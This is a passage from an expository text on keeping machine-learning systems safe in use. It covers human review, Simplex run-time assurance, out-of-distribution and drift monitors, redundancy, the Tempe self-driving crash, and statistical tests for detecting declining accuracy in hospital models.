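Warnings and training do not seem to be enough to stop people from following wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray study in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six written cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Training did not remove the effect, but it may have reduced it, which the trial could not test because it had no untrained group.

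Explanations also have a mixed record, because a plausible one can increase people's trust in an output without helping them judge whether it is correct. In a report by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system produces its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. These ideas are reasonable, but the mammography experiment did not test them, and showing probabilities will help only if they are calibrated.

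The type of task probably matters more. Sánchez suggests that AI support works best when a person can check the output quickly, as when a system marks a spot on an image and the radiologist looks at it. A doctor checking a full written diagnosis has to repeat much of the reasoning, and few will do so on a busy day. This explanation fits the existing trials, though none was designed to test it. If it is right, systems should present outputs in a form that people can verify, and reviewers should have the time and information to do so. Reviewers might also record their own opinion before they see the model's, though this would take up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

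An organisation also has to measure whether its reviewers catch errors, as Marcus Schabacker, the head of the US patient safety organisation ECRI, argues in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray, but if the clinician only glances at it, the hospital still won't know how often clinicians catch serious mistakes. Schabacker wants hospitals to define what the reviewer must check, audit whether the check works, and decide who has the authority to overrule the system or stop using it.

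Such an audit needs enough errors to estimate how often a reviewer catches them. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases, 500 reviewed cases contain only about ten errors, and a reviewer who catches five of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. A hospital can get a more precise estimate by adding old cases with deliberately wrong outputs to a test session, where no patient is at risk. The session should also include correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

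## How does a running system catch a wrong output and stay safe?

Human review is too slow for many systems. A flight controller issues commands many times a second, and a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres in the second a person might need to notice a fault. Ashmore and colleagues contrast such systems with a smart camera, whose owner can delete a bad photo. A wrong steering command can't be undone once the car has turned, so the system has to detect it and replace it with a safe output before it does harm.

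The second step requires a safe alternative, such as returning to ordinary care in an emergency department. Some systems lack one. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air while engineers look for the fault.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for catching wrong outputs and keeping a running system safe is the **Simplex architecture**, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers first used it to test new controllers and install updates on running systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

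*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast, complicated one. They run the fast program first, allow it only to rearrange the items, and then check in a single pass that the list is in order. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

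A steering command is harder to check, because often nobody can say what the correct command would have been. Sha's solution is to check whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. The design has three parts:

- The complex controller performs well, but engineers cannot prove that it is safe. It may be a neural network.
- The simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
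- The monitor decides which of the two is in control.

They work together as follows.

1. Before the system enters service, engineers calculate its **recoverable set**. This is the set of states, such as combinations of position and speed, from which the simple controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on.
2. In each control cycle, the complex controller proposes a command.
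3. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
4. If that state is in the recoverable set, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. The monitor hands control back once the system is safe and stable again, a step that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) includes among the monitor's duties.

A system can obey all its safety limits and still be beyond recovery. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 mph towards a wall two feet away. The car has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

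For a car that brakes at a constant rate, the boundary of the recoverable set is easy to calculate:

distance needed = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs 10 + 29 = 39 metres to stop. If a wet road cuts the deceleration to 4 m/s², it needs 60 metres. A monitor set for a dry road would brake too late in the rain, and one set for a wet road would often brake too early on a dry one.

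For more complicated machines, engineers may be able to prove recovery from only some of the states from which the machine could recover, so the monitor has to interrupt the complex controller more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reduces this problem for mobile robots by recalculating the set of recoverable states for current conditions and choosing among several simple controllers.

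Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight control software is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had then been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary controller can handle.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the design's safety proof does not depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can retrain or otherwise change that controller without repeating the proof.

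But engineers have to verify everything the proof does depend on. Sha lists three requirements: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, the simple controller must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the engineers have planned for. One engineer whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed said this means protecting memory and communications in a car where critical and non-critical software run side by side. Another objected that safety had moved from the model to the monitor, when it should come from both. Hobbs and colleagues also say that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller, because a bad one would keep pushing the system to the edge of the recoverable set, where any mistake in the calculation matters most.

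### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach **run-time assurance**. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens at most about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers also cannot inspect a neural network line by line as they would ordinary flight software. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) notes that nothing in the network's code can be traced to a design requirement.

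Run-time assurance has saved pilots from their own errors and incapacity. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

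That system takes over completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version that blends the pilot's command with a safe one:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The backup command begins a level 180-degree turn. The software predicts what would happen if the aircraft started this turn now, and h is the smallest safety margin during that turn. The constant β sets how early the software begins to intervene. With β = 1, the backup command has a weight of 5% at a margin of 3, 50% at a margin of 0.7, and 100% when no margin is left.

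In September 2024, the researchers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried the software on a modified F-16 in 14 test scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the software kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. In another, the software kept the pilot's commands between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured force went over the limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded with a slight delay.

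The researchers count all 14 scenarios as successes. Even if these were independent trials, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, so most of the confidence has to come from the mathematical proof. The proof applies to a simplified aircraft, modeled as a single point flying without wind, and the small excesses in g-force arose because the actual response differed from the commanded one. The tests also did not include a learned controller, which might produce stranger commands than a pilot would.

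Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration of a supervised neural network. The network planned how to avoid another aircraft, a conventional planner produced a backup plan, and a monitor predicted both paths before choosing one. The engineers also tried it with a deliberately defective network. Networks can have unintended defects too. In a separate mathematical analysis of a collision-avoidance network, Cofer and two colleagues confirmed that it always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but found that it could fail to turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance.

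All these monitors depend on accurate information about the system's state. An aircraft can measure its altitude with instruments that are independent of the neural network. A self-driving car has to infer from its sensors whether there is a person ahead, and if its monitor relies on the same perception model that missed the person, the monitor will approve the command to drive on. For a sepsis model, no equation defines the states from which a patient can recover. In such cases, engineers have to look for statistical signs that an output may be wrong.

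### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

One such sign is an input unlike the training data. Engineers usually measure this in one of four ways:

- Distance measures how far an input lies from the training examples, taking into account which measurements normally go together.
- Reconstruction error comes from a second network, which compresses each input and tries to rebuild it. The network learned to do this on familiar inputs, so a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar one. The SMIRK braking system, which a later section covers, uses this method.
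- Confidence is the probability the model gives to its top answer. A low value triggers the alarm.
- Disagreement compares several models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on others.

The distance method can catch combinations that a simple range check would miss. Suppose two measurements have a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together, and each is expressed in standard deviations from its average. The squared distance from the average case is

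d² = (x₁² − 2 × 0.9 × x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − 0.9²)

A patient who is 2 above average on both measurements has a distance of about 2, which is unremarkable. A patient who is 2 above on one and 2 below on the other has a distance of about 9, because that combination almost never occurs, even though each value is ordinary on its own.

All four methods can miss unfamiliar inputs. The network that rebuilds images may copy a simple unfamiliar image very well. Models trained on the same data may agree on a wrong answer. Confidence can also be high when the model is completely wrong, as it was for the network-attack detector in the previous section.

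*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), by Jingyang Zhang, Jingkang Yang and colleagues, compared dozens of such methods on standard image collections, and no method was best on all of them. On the largest collection, a monitor that used only the model's top probability had an AUROC of about 0.76 on unfamiliar images that resembled the training categories and 0.85 on images that looked very different. A newer method, which trims the network's internal signals before scoring them, reached 0.96 on the very different images but only 0.78 on the similar ones. The standard distance method scored about 0.55 on the similar images, hardly better than guessing. Engineers who test a monitor only on very different inputs will therefore overestimate how well it works.

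More recently, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues have doubted that better scoring can solve the problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), they argue that a model trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two. A picture of an aeroplane may happen to have some of those features, and the model will then confidently label it a cat or a dog. A monitor that relies on uncertainty has a similar weakness, because it may rate an ordinary photo of an animal that could be either as more suspicious than the aeroplane.

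Monitors also have mathematical limits. A monitor has to accept most ordinary inputs to be usable, and it will miss any unfamiliar input that falls within the range it accepts. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved in 2021 that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which unfamiliar inputs will occur. Zhen Fang and colleagues showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that a monitor cannot reliably learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if the two overlap, although it can under some narrower conditions.

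Engineers can supply the missing assumption by listing the hazards they expect, such as fog, a dirty lens or a new camera, and testing the monitor on each. They can detect some hazards without statistics. For example, a one-line check of the file type would have caught the change that ruined the Toronto kidney model's predictions.

Joris Guérin and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches, because a model often handles unfamiliar inputs correctly and gets some familiar ones wrong. A monitor that flags every foggy image and nothing else may raise many useless alarms if the model handles fog well, and it will miss every error on a clear day.

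### How many alarms are real?

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of the wrong ones but also raises an alarm on 5% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, we would expect:

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are real. The monitor still reduces undetected errors from 1% of outputs to 0.1%, but the system has to use its fallback for almost 6% of outputs, most of which were correct.

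Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how harmful the fallback is. Here it prevents 90 errors but triggers 585 fallbacks, so it reduces total harm only if an undetected error is more than 6.5 times as harmful as a fallback. A doctor's second look at an X-ray easily meets that condition. Sudden braking on a motorway may not, because the car behind may be too close to stop.

Improving the model can make alert fatigue worse. If the model's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the monitor stays the same, fewer than 2% of alarms are real. At the original 1% error rate, the monitor's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real.

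False alarms are especially troublesome in a fast system. If a car's monitor checks ten images a second, a false alarm rate of 5% means one false alarm every two seconds. Engineers often respond by requiring several alarms in a row. If alarms on successive images were independent, three in a row would occur by mistake only about once every 14 minutes. But a monitor that catches a real error on 90% of images would catch it on all of the first three only 73% of the time, and waiting for two more images would delay the response by a fifth of a second. Successive images also look alike, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two as well.

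### Do two channels fail together?

A system can also detect errors by running two separate channels and comparing their outputs. If the outputs differ, it switches to its fallback. The danger is that both channels fail at once.

If each channel fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause that affects both. Then

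P(both fail) = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

This is about once in 10,000 uses, or a hundred times as often. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared failures, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help.

Running identical copies of a system protects against a broken chip but not against a design mistake, because every copy contains the same mistake. *GURU* (2026) identifies such mistakes in software as the main concern for common-cause failures in the digital control systems of nuclear plants. The usual defence is to design the redundant channels differently from one another.

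Different designs can still fail on the same inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) tested 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the versions separately from one specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. Independence would predict about a tenth as many shared failures, but the students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

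The experiment still shows a benefit from using separate versions. In the published counts, an average version failed about 700 times in a million. If a vote among three versions fails whenever at least two of them do, an average trio would have failed about 37 times in a million, or 19 times less often than one version. If the versions had failed independently, the trio would have failed only about once in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

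Separate versions also cost money that could have improved a single one. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's work, models the chance that software runs for a time t without failing as

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is complexity, E is the effort spent on the software and k is a constant. Take a program that fails once in ten years on average. The table shows the chance of getting through one year if the total effort stays the same.

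| Design | Chance of no system failure in a year |
|---|---|
| One version | 90% |
| Three versions that vote, each with a third of the effort | 83% |
| One complex version and a backup a tenth as complex, each with half the effort | 99.6% |

The formula is an assumption about how software behaves, and the last two rows also assume that failures are independent. The last row requires perfect switching as well, and its backup provides only the essential functions. Even so, the comparison explains why Sha preferred one simple backup to several complex versions.

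Machine learning models may share failures more readily than programs do, because developers often train them on similar data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Comparing two models' answers cannot detect an error when both make the same one.

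*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends pairing different kinds of algorithm or sensor instead, so that the channels share fewer weaknesses. A radar and a camera are less likely to fail in the same fog than two cameras. Engineers should still count joint failures on the same test cases rather than multiply the two failure rates. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a joint failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a joint failure.

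### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

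| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
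| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ended, an alarm sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but much of the failure was in the software that used their data. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

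Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Whenever a situation called for very hard braking, the software held back while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. During that second, the car covered about 19 of the 22 metres between it and the woman.

Once the delay ended, a second rule applied. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² (0.71 g), but it would brake that hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though a slower impact is less likely to kill.

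Removing the delay alone might not have saved her. Braking at 0.71 g from the moment the software detected the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, if the car had reached that deceleration at once. But another limit restricted how quickly braking could build up, so the impact speed would still have been at least 30 mph. The limits made sense for a comfortable ride, but they also applied in emergencies.

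The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are normal. In its formal finding, it criticised the design for ruling out hard braking when that could only make a crash less severe. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. But Uber had made this one person the main fallback, after removing the second operator from its cars about five months earlier.

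Volvo had also built the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber disabled them whenever its own software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British test with a moving dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

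When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. It also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. It gradually eliminated the one-second delay.

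## How can a slow loss of accuracy be detected?

Runtime monitors and fallbacks handle one output at a time, so they are little help if a sepsis model that used to catch 80 of every 100 cases now catches 70. To detect this decline, a hospital has to decide what to measure, how many cases it needs, and what to do while it waits for outcomes.

### Three kinds of change

*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* divides the data changes that make a model decay into three types.

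| What changes | Technical name | Example | Visible without ground truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Covariate shift | The average patient gets older | Yes |
| How common the outcome is | Prior probability shift, or label shift | An epidemic makes a disease more common | Only indirectly, through changed inputs or scores |
| The risk that goes with given inputs | Concept drift | A hospital changes its criteria for a diagnosis | No |

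Changes in the inputs, in the outcomes and in the relationship between them often occur together. When a disease becomes more common, more patients arrive with its symptoms, and those symptoms also become stronger evidence of the disease. Most monitoring begins with the inputs because they are available immediately.

### Tests for changed inputs

The **population stability index** (PSI) comes from credit scoring. Engineers sort an input into bins and compare each bin's share of old and new cases:

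PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose a hospital's patients have become older since it built its model.

| Age | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.6) = 0.102 |
| 45 to 65 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 65 | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(2) = 0.139 |
| Total | | | 0.241 |

Under one common convention, a PSI between 0.1 and 0.25 is a moderate change and anything higher is a large one. Another convention sets the alarm at 0.2. The hospital's 0.241 would trigger an alarm under the second convention but count as moderate under the first. Neither threshold depends on how much harm a change does.

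The PSI formula also doesn't adjust for sample size. If nothing has changed and the old sample is large, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (number of bins − 1) / (number of new cases). With ten bins, that is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from an unchanged census dataset. PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. A ward that sees 50 patients a day should therefore pool several days of data before using PSI.

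The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov test** takes sample size into account. For every possible value of an input, it compares the share of old cases and the share of new cases at or below that value. Its statistic is the largest gap:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 40% of the old patients but only 30% of the new ones are under 50, and no other age gives a bigger gap, D is 0.10. With 10,000 old patients and about 190 new ones, this gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 of each, even a gap of 2 percentage points is significant, although it may make no difference to patients' care.

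Both methods examine one input at a time, so they can miss a change in how inputs combine. **Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they become more different:

MMD² = average similarity among old records + average similarity among new records − 2 × average similarity between old and new records

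If records are as similar between the two groups as within them, the result is about zero. To find out whether a higher value could be due to chance, engineers shuffle the "old" and "new" labels among the records many times and recalculate the result each time.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of applying these tests to two collections of small images. They added noise, rotated images, removed examples of one category and made other changes, then counted how often each method detected the change. Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests did about as well as MMD. The best method overall ran those tests on the image classifier's output probabilities rather than the pixels. With 1,000 new images, it detected 70% of the changes, compared with 54% for the same tests on raw pixels. Hospitals can apply this method to any model whose scores they store.

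Its success depended heavily on the size of the change.

| New images | Small changes detected | Medium changes detected | Large changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

A slow loss of accuracy usually begins with small changes, which these tests are worst at detecting. Comparing new cases with a fixed reference period, instead of with the previous month, makes such changes easier to detect. If the share of patients over 65 rises by half a percentage point a month, no monthly comparison will look unusual, but after three years the share will be 18 points higher.

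The ranking of methods may not hold for hospital records. In Singh's experiment, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with default settings almost never detected a change in one of 14 inputs, even when the change added 20 years to people's ages. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected drift on up to 90% of days. Naveed and colleagues found that live evaluations of monitoring methods are rare, so few studies could settle the question.

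### Drift without harm and harm without drift

A model can tolerate a change in its inputs if it has learned a rule that still works. Rabanser and colleagues tested a classifier on photographs showing objects from the opposite side to those in its training data. The tests clearly detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. To tell whether a change is harmful, the researchers suggest training a second model to distinguish old cases from new ones, then asking an expert to label the cases it most confidently classifies as new. If the main model gets many of those wrong, the change is probably harmful. In their simulations, this method needed far fewer labels than the number of images the tests needed to detect the shift.

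Whether a model appears to have lost accuracy can depend on the measure used. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2016 and 2017 visits to an emergency department near Perth, Australia, to predict which patients would need admission. They then tested it on 455,496 visits there from 2018 to 2023. The PSI for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, but the AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 on the original data.

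The expected calibration error rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, and the model's forecast of beds needed was wrong by an average of 7.4 a day. Anyone who monitored only the AUROC would have missed this and concluded that the drift was harmless. An error of 4.7 points in the same direction for all of the department's roughly 208 daily patients would amount to nearly ten beds. On the original data, the bed forecast was wrong by only 0.04 a day. That is too favourable a baseline because the model had learned from those visits, but the later error would still matter to a bed manager.

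The same pattern appeared in systems that staff were using. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. The sepsis system's AUROC was 0.80 before release, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 afterwards. Its calibration slope fell sooner, from 0.99 to 0.86 and then 0.69 over the same periods. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the model's risk estimates are too extreme.

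Changes in patients' demographics had almost no association with the loss of calibration in any of the four systems, but missing inputs had a much stronger association. Before or alongside the loss of calibration, more vital signs and laboratory results were absent or late when the models made their predictions. Software can count missing inputs immediately, whereas outcomes took 3 to 14 days to arrive for the sepsis system and up to eight weeks for a diagnostic system. Four systems in one organisation are too few to establish a general rule, and the study measured associations, not causes. But counting missing and late inputs takes so little effort that a hospital could reasonably start without stronger evidence.

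Harm can also occur when every input looks normal. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a test of a model on 152 later patients. Neither the six inputs nor the outcome rate had changed significantly, and the AUROC was 0.88. However, the calibration slope was only 0.58. The sample was too small to rule out drift. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing these 152 patients with 928 earlier ones would miss any gap between the two cumulative distributions smaller than about 12 percentage points. A small hospital would face the same uncertainty.

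Models also decay at very different speeds. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes Hong Kong models that were each trained on a single year of records. On patients from 2018, the model trained on 2008 records had an AUROC of 0.852 and the one trained on 2017 records had 0.878, so the nine-year gap made little difference to how well they ranked patients. By contrast, Vela and colleagues found that performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that this figure does not predict what share of medical models will decline. A hospital therefore has to measure how quickly its own models decay.

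### How many outcomes are enough?

Once outcomes arrive, a hospital can measure accuracy directly, but it needs enough of them to tell a real fall from bad luck. Suppose sensitivity used to be 80% and the hospital wants to know if it has fallen to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of true cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

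where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% limits. With p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.7,

n = [(0.658 + 0.386) / 0.1]² ≈ 109

The hospital would look at 109 patients who had the condition and start an investigation if the model had caught 80 or fewer of them. If 7% of patients have the condition, the hospital would need to check about 1,560 patients to find 109 cases.

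| Fall in sensitivity | True cases needed | Patients needed at 7% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 29 | 410 |
| 80% to 70% | 109 | 1,560 |
| 80% to 75% | 420 | 6,000 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. A hospital that scores 2,000 patients a month can detect a fall to 70% in under four weeks. The smallest of the three Tennessee hospitals described earlier had 905 usable cases a year and would need about 21 months. At the first hospital, detecting the same fall in a subgroup that makes up 2% of patients would take more than three years.

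In each of these settings, by the time the test has enough data, the model has missed about 11 more patients than it would have previously, because 10% of 109 cases is about 11. The small hospital takes longer to reach 109 cases. It can test only for large falls in accuracy, or it can pool its results with other hospitals that use the same model. Pooling helps detect faults in the model itself, but it can hide a local fault such as a broken laboratory feed.

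A small hospital can also use data from every patient by comparing the model's average predicted risk with the proportion who develop the condition. If the average predicted risk is 7% but only 5% of patients now develop the condition, about 910 patients are enough to detect the difference. This check cannot detect that a model ranks patients badly if its average is right, so it can only supplement the sensitivity test.

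All these numbers are reliable only if someone finds the missed cases. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients whom the model flags, the records will contain few missed cases and sensitivity will look close to 100%. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that medical statisticians have known this problem as verification bias since the 1980s. Testing a small random sample of unflagged patients would correct the bias.

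### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test. If a large hospital tests a new batch of patients every month and nothing changes, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

If a model's accuracy has not changed, a year of independent weekly tests at the 5% significance level has a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Repeatedly checking accumulating data against the same limit also makes a false alarm more likely, because random variation can push the result past the limit at any check.

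The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 12 monthly tests, each test can have a false alarm rate of at most 0.42%. This makes each test less sensitive to real changes, so the test above would need about 208 true cases a month instead of 109. Singh also reports that the correction cut false alarms, but the study's detailed counts are identical with and without it, so they do not support that conclusion.

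**Control charts**, which factories have used for about a century, suit continuous monitoring better. Engineers plot a running statistic and investigate when it crosses a limit. A common type for small, lasting changes is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To watch for a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the software updates a score S after every true case:

- If the model missed the case, add ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.405.
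- If the model caught it, add ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.134.
- If S drops below zero, set it back to zero.

At 80% sensitivity, S falls by 0.026 per case on average, so it stays near zero. At 70%, it rises by 0.028 per case. With an alarm limit of 3, false alarms occur about once every 800 true cases, and the chart detects a fall to 70% after about 80 true cases on average. A higher limit would make false alarms rarer but delay detection. The hospital does not have to wait for a complete batch, and the chart accumulates evidence from week to week.

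*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) applied a more elaborate CUSUM to a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The chart's limit changes over time to keep the total chance of a false alarm during the whole monitoring period below a chosen level. Statisticians call a method with this guarantee a **sequential test**. The chart raised an alarm about the unchanged model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version that the researchers kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

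A **conformal martingale** gives a similar guarantee without assuming how the data are distributed. It works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced the idea in 2003.

1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Give each new case a strangeness score, such as the one used in conformal prediction, which is high when the model was badly wrong.
3. Rank the case among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
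4. Multiply the stake by 1.5 if the case is in the stranger half, and by 0.5 if it is not.
5. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, and the chance that a stake of 1 ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. If 70% of cases start to fall in the stranger half, a stake of 1 reaches 20 after about 40 cases. However, the stake shrinks during a long quiet period and then has to recover before it can raise an alarm. Engineers can restart the bet regularly, but the 1 in 20 limit then applies only to each separate run. A score that uses only inputs needs no outcomes, but it will also raise alarms about harmless drift.

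### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from its recent inputs and scores alone. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of held-out cases, and the least confident 10% of its answers on those cases have a confidence below 70%. If 18% of next month's answers fall below 70%, the method estimates that accuracy has dropped to 82%.

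The best form of the method had an average error of 1 to 5 percentage points when estimating accuracy on altered versions of a large photograph collection, compared with 6 to 9 points for averaging the model's confidence. Its error rose to 7 to 18 points when the new photographs showed types of object that were absent from the training data, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal within a known category. The method assumes that a given level of confidence goes with the same chance of being right as before, which was badly wrong for the network-attack detector described earlier.

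Garg and colleagues proved that no method can avoid such assumptions. Perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs determines accuracy only if it also determines the true risk for each new input, which is what the model is meant to predict. Estimating accuracy without outcomes is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best possible model.

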